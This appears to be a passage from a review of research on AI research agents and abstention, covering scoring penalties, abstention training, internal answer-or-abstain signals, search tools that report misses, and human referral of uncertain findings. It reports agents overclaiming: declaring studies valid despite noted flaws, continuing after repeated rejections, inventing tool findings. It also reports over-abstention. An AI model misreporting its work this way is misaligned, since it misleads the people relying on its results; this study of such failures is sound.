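The first row measures whether the claims in a paper fit the evidence in that paper. If faulty code produces a wrong number and the agent describes that number carefully, the paper can still score well. This is probably the main reason the high scores and the overlooked errors can both be real. In the last week of the experiment, one laboratory started a journal whose AI reviewers ran the submitted code and caught flaws that text-only AI review had missed. Fei and colleagues saw a similar difference. A single call to a language model that read only the transcript found 63.5% of the problems experts had identified, while their judge with access to the files found 80.7%.

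The comparison with people may also favour the agents because AI judges may prefer the way AI systems write. The human papers were also more ambitious, since 89% of them introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Accurately describing a small variation on an existing test is easier than judging how far a new idea will apply. A score of 9.32 is therefore weak evidence that the agents would be better calibrated than people on the same question.

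An agent can also correct its errors publicly and still overstate null results, because the two involve different skills. It has to notice an error, such as a bug or a mislabelled column, to retract a claim, but avoiding an overstated null requires considering how large an effect the experiment could have missed. An agent that reports "this change has no effect" after an experiment too small to rule out a useful effect has overclaimed, even though the report looks modest and a colleague checking the code would find no error.

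A count of negative findings is a poor measure of honesty. A group that reports as many negative results as positive ones does not habitually hide failures, but it may still conclude too firmly from weak experiments that something does not work. Other agents may then abandon a good idea.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which only 10 of 37 manuscripts from autonomous systems passed an automated review. Human reviewers still found fabricated or unsupported claims among those 10.

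### Literature reviews

An agent reviewing literature has no experiment of its own to rerun, so it has to judge the strength of other people's evidence. Medicine has the most developed rules for this. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of treatments, rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers lower the rating if the trials have design flaws, disagree with one another, include too few patients or studied a different kind of patient, or if unfavourable trials probably went unpublished. Reviewers can therefore be very uncertain whether a drug works even when five small trials all favour it.

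An agent that mainly summarises results would miss the reasons for doubt, which are often in the methods section or, for unpublished trials, not in any paper. It would find five favourable trials and report a benefit.

A review can also be inconclusive because the reviewer finds no relevant studies, but the search may have missed some. Suppose two suitable trials exist, and an agent's search has a 60% chance of finding each one independently. It will miss both 16% of the time and wrongly report that no trials exist. In the 800 runs that Fei and colleagues examined, 54.9% had thin search coverage, and 19.0% contained citations that did not support the sentence they were attached to. Those agents searched the literature as one stage of a larger project, so a system built for systematic reviews might do better. Either kind of system should report its databases, search terms and dates when it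 finds no studies, so that readers can judge whether the search was likely to have missed any.

Published reviews also make these systems harder to test, because an agent that finds the Cochrane review online can copy its conclusion, including the words "very uncertain", without assessing any trial. For a fair test, evaluators have to block the review and any page that repeats its findings, then check whether the agent reaches the same level of certainty from the trials alone.

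### Do the errors run towards overclaiming?

Most known errors in complete investigations are overclaims, such as claims of success, claims that a study is finished or claims that an effect is absent. But the researchers were mainly looking for overclaims, and their tests gave agents few chances to underclaim.

None of the eight electrolyte studies met every requirement, so an agent could hardly have understated its results unless it had declared a complete failure. In the open-ended tasks that Fei and colleagues used, the AI judge assessed the quality of the process, not whether the agent reached the published conclusion. The judge might therefore have missed an agent that called a question inconclusive when its data could have settled it. Excessive caution does occur in narrower tests. Some of the agents compared with POPPER missed nearly every true effect in the gene data, and training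 made some search agents more likely to withhold an answer after finding good evidence.

Researchers could test for both overclaiming and excessive caution by giving an agent the same full investigation with either a large or a small dataset. Suppose a treatment raises a score by 0.3 standard deviations. A standard test would detect the effect more than 99% of the time with 500 patients in each group, but only about 15% of the time with 20 in each group. The agent's abstract should therefore claim an effect with the large dataset and usually report an inconclusive result with the small one. An agent that overclaims would write much the same abstract for both, while one that is too cautious would withhold a conclusion even with the large dataset.

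## Why do systems answer anyway, and what changes that?

Many of the agents described above noticed the problem before they answered, so better detection alone would not have stopped them. They noted that a gene was missing and named it anyway, or listed unfinished analyses and declared the study valid. Researchers have proposed several explanations, from how people score models to how models process a question, and most of these suggest a fix. A fix can also cause over-abstention, so developers have to weigh the errors it prevents against the correct answers it loses.

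### Scoring that rewards a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because most tests score a blank answer the same as a wrong one, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers use these scores to choose data and training methods, so over time they favour models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and an error loses L points. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p) × L from answering. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence level t, the penalty should be

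L = t/(1 − t).

The expected score is then positive only if p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t. This is Chow's rule applied to exam scoring. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so a model that is 75% sure has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 and gains nothing by answering. The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would lower the threshold to 67%. Giving 0.75 points for a blank and none for an error creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3.

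The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give an abstention 3 or 4 points out of 10 and an answer with invented facts 5 or 6. At least one developer, Anthropic, has since used a penalty for errors. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each error. This makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a threshold that is too low for a safety test.

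Kalai and colleagues tested whether penalties would make a simple safeguard look worthwhile. With the safeguard, a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. They did not test whether scores with penalties lead developers to build more cautious models. The table shows the results on 4,326 factual questions, without and then with the safeguard. The error rates were calculated from the published scores.

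| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score when told that an error loses 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's ordinary accuracy. GPT-5 loses 7 right answers per 100 questions but avoids 30 errors, which is a good trade for most research uses. Grok 4 loses 13 right answers and avoids 32 errors. When the question includes the penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard raises all four scores.

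Stating the penalty also helped without the safeguard. When each error lost 1 point, GPT-5 scored 0.05 if the question did not mention the penalty and 0.18 if it did. But penalties don't always correct overconfidence. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

Accuracy can be misleading, as a comparison of two smaller OpenAI models shows. On the same questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and withheld the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first despite its many more wrong answers. When the instructions told both models always to answer, GPT-5-mini gained about 6 right answers per 100 questions and 56 wrong ones, which suggests that most of the answers it had withheld would have been wrong.

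### Rewarding abstention during training

Developers can also use this kind of scoring in reinforcement learning. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an error and a value c between 0 and 1 for abstaining.

With standard training methods, rewarding abstention can teach a model to abstain almost every time. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and c = 0.4 for abstaining, and a model solves a type of problem 10% of the time. Abstaining then earns four times as much on average as trying, so the model abstains more often and has fewer successes to learn from. Once it abstains almost every time, the updates that could correct it shrink towards zero. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to abstain on every training problem at c = 0.4. A small program that had to solve mazes or retreat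 to a safe square always retreated when c was 0.3 or more, and almost never did when c was 0.1.

Arora and colleagues' alternative, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) × log P(right) + c × log(1 − P(wrong)).

The logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, so training still strongly encourages a model to attempt answers when it has almost stopped succeeding. With this change, the 1.7-billion-parameter model ended training answering 21% of problems correctly and withholding an answer on 58%.

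They also trained a model with 4 billion parameters to follow instructions that set how cautious it should be. On AIME, a difficult math competition, moving from the boldest to the most cautious instruction cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. The model got at most 20.9% right at the boldest setting, so it must have withheld at least 73% of its answers at the most cautious one. Withholding that many at random would have removed about three-quarters of its right answers, so the model was withholding answers selectively.

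Even so, at most two-thirds of the answers it still gave were right. The reward for abstaining was 0.8 at this setting, so an answer was justified only above 80% confidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

This training is easy in mathematics because software can check each answer. To train a research agent the same way, a developer would need many investigations where somebody knows whether the data can settle the question. Simulated experiments with large and small samples could supply them.

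### A literature with few null results

Models may also learn from published science that most hypotheses succeed. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the background and central puzzle of recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked them for hypotheses. The preprints' authors, 6,749 in all, rated the hypotheses.

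Bao and colleagues based the finding about null hypotheses on a classifier rather than on those ratings. They trained it to detect hypotheses that claim no effect, no difference or no relationship. Human authors rarely proposed such hypotheses, and every model proposed them even less often, including two agents that could search the web. Bao and colleagues call publication bias the "simplest explanation", because scientists publish more positive findings than null ones and models learn from what they publish. They did not test this by training a model on a more balanced literature. Presenting the models with a puzzle may also have encouraged them to propose an explanation rather than a null hypothesis.

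Bao and colleagues also analyzed 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with no null claims was falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and rose afterwards, more strongly in medicine, where AI use is more common. They attribute the rise to language models, but this analysis is similarly limited, because other changes in publishing during those years could have contributed.

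Proposing few null hypotheses is different from failing to abstain, because "no effect" is also a conclusion. A system could propose only positive hypotheses and still report that its data settled none of them.

Publication bias could affect abstention by changing what a system expects before it sees the data. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that research agents inherit this bias. It compares psychology's published record, in which perhaps 92% of hypotheses appear successful, with a project in which about 36% of 100 studies replicated. Suppose a new experiment gives a result that is twice as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. An agent that starts out 92% confident in the hypothesis becomes 96% confident, while one that starts at 36% rises to 53%. If an agent must be 90% confident to report a finding, the first reports one and the second abstains, although both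 interpreted the same weak evidence correctly.

Chauhan also argues that the bias grows as an agent retrieves papers, writes about them and passes its work to an automated reviewer. Multiplying the bias by 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 at these stages makes it about 2.18 times as large. Chauhan chose these numbers with other research in mind but did not measure them in any agent, so the result only illustrates how small biases could compound.

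The proposed fixes are databases of null results, tests of whether agents notice retracted papers, and disclosure of developers' training data. Chauhan does not test their effect, so it is unknown how often they would make systems abstain when they should answer. A database of null results could also cause new errors unless it marks which results are informative.

### Training for longer reasoning

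Developers often train reasoning models with rewards for correct final answers. The AbstentionBench study (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) raised the concern that this training makes them less likely to abstain. According to *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), the study tested 20 models on 20 datasets with unanswerable questions and found that reasoning training reduced abstention performance by 24% on average, even in subjects where these models excel.

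Newer open models show the same weakness. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested reasoning models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to abstain if it was. They still abstained less reliably than the ordinary versions of the same models and than 83 people who took a similar test. The comparison with people is somewhat uneven because the human participants saw examples first and had to label each question as answerable or not.

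The models usually identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their written reasoning but kept reasoning, much like the research agents that found a flaw and kept going. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training causes the problem, but the paired models can differ in other ways. For example, they compared a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Llama with Meta's instruction-tuned Llama, which went through different training.

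Reasoning training doesn't always lead to guessing, either. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are both reasoning models from the same company, but GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the factual questions above, while o4-mini declined 3%. The behavior the developer rewards may matter more than how long the model reasons.

Tsvilodub and colleagues' fix penalises a model for continuing to reason after it has determined whether anything essential is missing. It improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%, and they report that the models retained their ability to answer. However, about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and the training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks. The models may have partly learned to recognise those benchmarks' flawed questions, and might suspect flaws too often in ordinary work.

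Another option is to leave the solver unchanged and add a separate check. *Solving versus Verifying* describes a system for tax questions in which a second model call checks only for contradictions and can overrule the answer. This restored abstention in 70% to 83% of cases and reduced accuracy on sound questions by 0 to 5.1 points. Unlike a contradiction in a tax question, though, a sample that is too small may not be visible in the text.

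### A signal that does not reach the answer

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to see why they answer unanswerable questions. Before a model writes its first word, it computes a score for every word or word fragment it could start with. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score for a word or fragment that begins an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score for one that begins an admission such as "I don't know". In 97.6% of cases, the model went on to answer if the difference was positive and to abstain if it was negative.

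This difference correctly ranked an answerable question against an unanswerable one about 81% of the time, so the models had some information about which questions they could not answer. But for 27% of the unanswerable questions, the difference still favoured answering.

Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component of the model to find which ones affect whether it answers or abstains. They tuned the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, first while pushing every gate open and then while pushing every gate closed. The components whose gates resisted, typically about 5% of the total, were the ones that affected the decision. Those that promoted answering tended to act early, while those that promoted abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

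Strengthening the late components alone works poorly. It reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised unnecessary abstention from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small program that reads the components and decides whether to answer did better. It cut unnecessary abstention to 12.7%, and accuracy at deciding when to answer rose by 12.2 points, to 81.4%. Judging by these figures, the program still let the model answer about a quarter of the unanswerable questions, so most of the improvement came from abstaining less often when an answer was available.

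Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, compared the internal activity of 11 models on impossible mathematics and code questions with their activity on matched valid questions. The impossible questions break a formal rule. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but a model may answer 0. The difference in activity defines a direction in the model's internal space, and an impossible question lay further along it than a valid one 94% of the time.

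They then compared this direction with the one linked to refusing harmful requests. The similarity averaged 0.087, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The models' trained refusal of harmful requests therefore seems to rely on a different signal from the one that marks a question as impossible.

Du and Hu also added the direction to the models' activity while the models were writing their answers. In the clearest cases, this changed whether a model treated a question as invalid 33 to 52 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did. It could make a model treat more questions as invalid or fewer. At the highest strength, one model treated as invalid 35% of the valid code questions it had previously answered. The signal can therefore influence behaviour, but developers would need a way to apply it selectively before they could use it as a fix.

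These results apply only partly to research. Nguyen and colleagues' tests included passages that lacked the answer, and their decision program also worked on two larger models (27 and 35 billion parameters). On two new sets of questions, it improved accuracy by an average of 6.9 points. Du and Hu's method was much less convincing when a passage simply lacked the answer. In one such test, an apparent effect of 34 points fell to 4 once they excluded garbled output. Neither paper tests noisy measurements. Both methods need access to a model's internal activity, which outside users of commercial models do not have.

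### A search tool that can report a miss

A user can still change the tools a commercial model uses. Search tools normally return the closest passages, even when none contains the answer, so an agent gets irrelevant text when it should be told the search failed. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested a tool that instead reports that it found no reliable results and that its index may not contain the information.

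The researchers used 557 factual questions and a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Each agent attempted each question twice, once with the full collection and once after the researchers had removed every passage that could answer it. The table shows how often, in percent, the agents abstained when the answer was missing, averaged over the two sets of questions.

| Agent | Ordinary tool | Instruction to answer "unknown" without evidence | Tool reports no reliable results | Report also suggests another search or "unknown" |
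|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 19 | 94 | 97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31 | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 36 | 57 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 21 | 4 | 6 |
| Search-R1 | 0 | Not tested | 1 | 5 |

For the agents that responded, Qwen3-8B and Haiku, the rate of abstention depended on the wording. A bare code meaning "no result" raised average abstention from 21% to 70%, and the full explanation raised it to 76%. Returning the usual passages with a low-confidence warning raised it only to 24%, perhaps because the agents still had text to build an answer from.

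Search-R1 almost never abstained. Its training rewarded exact answers but not "unknown", so its behaviour fits the explanation based on scoring. In 72% of its wrong answers after a refusal, its reasoning included a finding that the tool never returned.

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory and were right on 39% of the questions without a supporting passage. Answering from memory may be useful to someone who only wants the answer, but it is a serious fault in a literature review unless the agent labels the answer as coming from memory.

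The instruction to answer "unknown" worked better on these two models, but Opus also gave fewer right answers. Per 100 questions, it abstained on 20 more, while its right answers fell by 16 and its wrong or hedged answers by only 4. Chandradevan and colleagues count hedged answers with wrong ones, so some of the lost right answers may be ones that Opus began to hedge. Instructions have worked better elsewhere. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), Bonagiri and colleagues found in 2025 that telling agents to quit when uncertain made them substantially safer with little loss of helpfulness.

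The main experiment understates the drawbacks of tool refusals. The researchers knew which passages they had removed, so the tool never refused an answerable question, and accuracy on those questions could not fall. A real tool has to detect its own failures. With Qwen3-8B, a simple detector designed to wrongly refuse at most 5% of answerable questions detected 16% of the missing answers in one set and 37% in the other. A stricter detector, which used a language model as judge, detected 61% and 71%, but it also refused 28% and 36% of the answerable questions, which an agent that obeys the tool would then leave unanswered.

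A statistics tool could often flag insufficient evidence more reliably than a search tool. Once someone has set the smallest effect that matters, the tool could return the test's power to detect it alongside the p-value. A power of 15%, for example, would give the agent an explicit reason to report an inconclusive result.

### Recognising a gap or learning a phrase

Qwen3-32B abstained almost every time the search tool reported a failure, but only 31% of the time when it had to judge irrelevant passages for itself. It had a suitable phrase for abstaining and used it when the tool reported the problem. Responding to these reports is enough if the tool is reliable, but it does not show that the agent can recognise insufficient evidence.

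GracefulRL gives better evidence of recognition, because the trained model lost far fewer right answers by abstaining than it would have by abstaining at random. The model's explanations are less informative. In three examples that Arora and colleagues print, it wrote almost the same sentence about not being confident in solving the problem, although in one it had found a discrepancy in its derivation and in another it mentioned only the problem's complexity and the time allowed.

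Arora and colleagues also tested the model on AbstentionBench, whose questions cover subjects far from the model's mathematical training. Its F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 with a fairly bold instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one. An ordinary Qwen3 model scored 0.590. Arora and colleagues describe this as a hint of generalisation, which seems right, although a model that always abstained would score 0.667 if half the questions called for abstention.

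A better test would repeat Zhang and Li's biology experiment with a repaired agent. An agent that had learned only to be cautious would abstain more often on every version of the data, while one that had learned to check the evidence would abstain more often only when the evidence was missing.

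## What happens when the question is passed to a person?

An agent that recognises it has insufficient evidence can defer by passing the question to a person. This improves the outcome only if the person is more likely than the system to be right about that question, has time to look into it, and does not simply accept the system's suggestion. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that do computational research, says that developers often cite a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what that person checks.

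### Is the reviewer more accurate?

A reviewer's overall record can be misleading, because a system refers the findings that are hardest for it to judge, and these may be hard for people too. Suppose a reviewer is right about 90% of all findings but only 70% of the referred ones, while the system's best guess on the referred ones is right 65% of the time. Sending 200 referred findings to this reviewer would then produce 140 right answers instead of 130. If the reviewer were right about 95% of the referred findings, the number would rise to 190. A team can estimate this gain only by measuring accuracy on referred findings, which requires following some of them until the correct answer is known.

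In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and so knew the questions unusually well, then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

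The authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. They found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. Kirgis and colleagues also report that the agents presented underpowered negative results as substantive findings, mistaking inconclusive results for informative nulls.

Automated reviewers had already pointed out many of the same faults. The agents had been told to send their drafts for AI review, and none of those reviews recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and continued. Both had given up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. A rule that referred the project to a person after three rejections might have brought in an expert while there was still time and money to start again.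 Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two papers are a small sample, although another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced nearly all the same failures. The agents did not consult the authors during the work, so the study shows what expert review can catch but not how much consulting them at the right time would have helped.

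Few reviewers are as well prepared as these authors, who had spent months on the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues describe how NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. One reviewer's verdict on a borderline finding is therefore weak evidence. A second, independent review would reveal some of the disagreement but double the time spent.

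An expert can also do worse than the system. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two candidates, and the company's agent, Co-Scientist, chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are far too few for a fair comparison, and the company had an obvious reason to publicise this result. But neither the expert nor the agent could settle the question by reading, so the useful step was to refer it to a laboratory.

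The specialists who worked on POPPER's tasks were not measurably more accurate than the system. A reviewer therefore needs the same options as the system, including "inconclusive" and a request for another experiment. If the referral form accepts only "true" or "false", a reviewer who also lacks sufficient evidence has to guess.

### How many cases can reviewers handle?

Suppose a system produces 1,000 findings a week and refers 20% of them to a person, and each referral takes 1.5 hours to review. The reviews would take 300 hours a week, which is full-time work for eight people at 37.5 hours each. In the earlier example, where review raised the number of right answers from 130 to 140, each additional right answer would take 30 hours of review. With the reviewer who is right 95% of the time, each would take 5 hours.

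A team with only five reviewers has 187.5 hours a week, enough for 125 cases at 90 minutes each. The other 75 join a queue, which grows to 750 cases after ten weeks. Clearing it would take the whole team six weeks, even if the system referred nothing new in that time. The reviewers could keep up by spending 56 minutes on each case, but they would probably miss more errors, and the approval records would look the same.

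An hour and a half may also be optimistic. Kirgis and colleagues report that experts took days to grade a whole paper in depth. At two working days each, 200 referrals a week would take 3,000 hours, or 80 reviewers. Review time depends on how much of the work a person has to check. Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads the Co-Scientist project, says in *Conjecture Machines* that a single invented claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output. Finding that claim may require a scientist with deep expertise, whose time is the hardest to get.

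Google DeepMind describes validation as the new bottleneck in science, because agents have made hypotheses easy to generate while tests remain slow and expensive. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, predicts "proof indigestion", in which AI produces mathematical results faster than people can review them. The account is based on interviews with ten of the company's own researchers and engineers and does not measure reviewing time, so it is stronger evidence that the bottleneck exists than of how large it is.

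Some checking does not need a person. If an agent writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, but that is much less to read. Most sciences have no equivalent check. An agent can propose a gene that might reverse cellular ageing, but even a fully automated laboratory has to wait for the cells to grow, so referring the question to more reviewers would not speed up the answer.

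When reviewers are short of time, a team should rank referrals by how much harm a review is likely to prevent per hour. A one-hour review that reduces the expected loss from 4 to 0.5 ranks above a ten-hour review that reduces it from 10 to 1, even though the second question matters more. The system can report the findings at the bottom of the list as inconclusive instead of leaving them in a queue. A growing queue also raises the penalty for each referral, so under Chow's rule the system needs less confidence to answer for itself. That may be acceptable for a cheap screening test, but a safety team should add reviewers or run fewer tests before it accepts less confident answers.

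A person can review referrals with the same cause together. If 60 of the 200 cases depend on whether one instrument was properly calibrated, the system should send the reviewer that question once and apply the answer to all 60. At 1.5 hours per case, this would save almost 90 hours.

### Does the system's suggestion influence the reviewer?

A reviewer who sees the system's leading answer may adopt it without checking, a tendency known as automation bias. Suppose a reviewer working alone would be right in 80% of referred cases, and the system's leading answer is right in 60%. If the reviewer accepts the system's answer without checking in half of the cases, accuracy falls to 70%, and the review improves on the system's answers by 10 percentage points instead of 20.

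Deferral makes overreliance on the system's suggestions worse, because the system refers the cases where those suggestions are least reliable. Someone who has seen it get 95% of routine findings right may trust it just as much on referred ones, even if it gets only 60% of those right. The referral should therefore include the system's accuracy on similar referred cases, not its overall accuracy.

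Most of the research Ding and colleagues review on this subject comes from outside automated science. In a large behavioural study, Naito and Shirado (2026) found that people who treated an AI as an authority on the future restricted their own choices and gave up guaranteed rewards, even when its predictions failed. Ding and colleagues suggest that a reviewer might likewise accept an agent's framing of a problem without testing it. This is plausible, but choosing a reward is quite different from reviewing an analysis.

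People can also trust a system too little. He et al. (2023) found that people who overestimated their own skill relied on AI less than they should have. He et al. (2024) tested an exercise meant to expose a model's weaknesses, and it made people rely on the model less overall without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Schemmer et al. (2023) found that whether explanations help depends on the circumstances, so a referral with a long justification may take longer to read without leading to a better judgement.

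How much a reviewer can help also depends on what they can see. Wang and Wang (2026) studied a coding agent whose human reviewers saw only its output. The agent never completed a full task, because many faults in the code could produce the same output and the reviewers could not tell which one to fix. Giving them access to the code restored progress. A reviewer who receives only a finished graph from a research agent is in a similar position, since the graph would look the same if the agent had dropped half the patients without reporting it.

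Narrowing the choice may work better than recommending an answer. Ding and colleagues describe a large study by Straitouri and colleagues (2025) in which an AI limited people's options to a calibrated subset, and the combination did better than either the people or the AI alone. If a research system assigned three hypotheses probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, it could send the reviewer the first two without saying which is more probable. The correct hypothesis would be missing from that list 20% of the time, so the reviewer should also be able to answer "neither".

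None of these studies, as Ding and colleagues describe them, gave a research agent's preferred answer to some expert reviewers and hid it from others. A laboratory could run this test on its own referrals by hiding the preferred answer in a random half of cases and comparing reviewers' accuracy once the truth is known. Until someone does, a sensible precaution is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. This takes longer, and it loses useful information if the reviewer never looks at the system's answer afterwards.

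A team can also check whether reviewers tell correct findings from wrong ones by including some findings it already knows to be wrong. If a reviewer approves 95% of the correct findings and 90% of the wrong ones, the review adds almost nothing. An ordinary log of approvals would not show this, because it records an approval the same way whether or not the reviewer checked the finding carefully.

### What a referral should contain

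A useful referral gives the question, the competing explanations, everything the system has tried, and the measurement or knowledge that would settle the matter. The agents that tried to reproduce the Milky Way study could have written one like this:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Question | Should this calculation include the parallax correction of +0.02 given in the original paper? |
| Competing explanations | The results differ from the published spread because of the missing correction, a different definition of the sample, or both |
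| Attempts | All 12 analyses, with results from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs |
| What is missing | An astronomer's judgement on whether the correction applies |
| What depends on it | Whether the spread is below a limit of 3 kiloparsecs |

An astronomer could probably answer that specific question in a few minutes. If the agent asked "Is our result correct?", the astronomer would have to find the problem first. The list of attempts would also show that only one analysis matched the published figure.

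Ding and colleagues' checklist covers part of this, though they wrote it for papers about research agents, not for referrals. They also checked how many of 24 systems already met five of its requirements.

| Disclosure | Systems that provide it |
|---|---|
| Where people take part in the work | 88% |
| Code | 83% |
| Number of attempts and how the system chose among them | 67% |
| Random seeds or records of the run | 38% |
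| How anyone checked that the result was new | 38% |

The 67% figure is approximate, because a second person who coded a sample of the systems agreed with the original coding of attempts and selection only 60% of the time. Agreement was 90% on whether a system released its materials, so the low figure for run records is more reliable. It is also more serious for referrals, because a reviewer needs those records.

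Under the proposed checklist, developers would also state where each baseline came from and how much they tuned it, register hypotheses in advance, and make sure that the system that produced a claim is not the only one that accepts it. Reporting the source and tuning of baselines would have exposed the weak baseline in the study of heating and cooling forecasts. The checklist does not include competing explanations or the missing measurement, so a laboratory would have to add both.

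Writing a good referral takes the agent more work than reporting low confidence, but usually less work than the reviewer would need to reconstruct the same information. If the agent cannot name anything that would settle the question, it should say so. The reviewer can then decide whether the question needs a new method or is not worth pursuing.

### Do agents ask at the right time?

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for help at the right times. The researchers took 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, and hid three to five essential details in each. In one task, an agent has to count "quick pit stops" in motor racing, but nothing defines "quick". Other tasks contain contradictory instructions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones.

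The agents could ask questions through a tool that stood in for a knowledgeable colleague. A language model behind the tool compared each question with the list of hidden details. It returned the missing detail if the agent had asked for it, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. An agent had to find all of a task's hidden details to complete it. For each model, the table shows the percentage of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts, the percentage of hidden details found by asking, and the percentage of questions that were relevant.

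| Model | Tasks | Completed with all details given | Completed when it had to ask | Hidden details found | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 |
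| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 |

The two GPT models rarely asked questions and filled the gaps with assumptions. On the database tasks, Gemini found far more of the hidden details but wasted almost two-thirds of its questions. Opus sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, much like the research agents that recorded a flaw but kept their conclusion.

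The completion rates give no credit for partial success. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four details, it finds all four only 14% of the time. A research report that resolves three of four uncertainties and flags the fourth would still be useful, so the share of details found is a better guide for research than the share of tasks completed.

Trinh and colleagues combine the last two columns into a score called Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, so that an agent can't score well by asking about everything. If an agent asks 50 questions to find four of five details, only 8% of its questions are relevant and its score is 14.5%.

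Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. When Opus had to base its questions on just the description of a database task, it found 11% of the hidden details, compared with 61% when it could explore the data. A laboratory therefore cannot rely on one round of questions at the start of a project. Somebody has to be available while the agent is working, or the agent has to save its state and wait for an answer.

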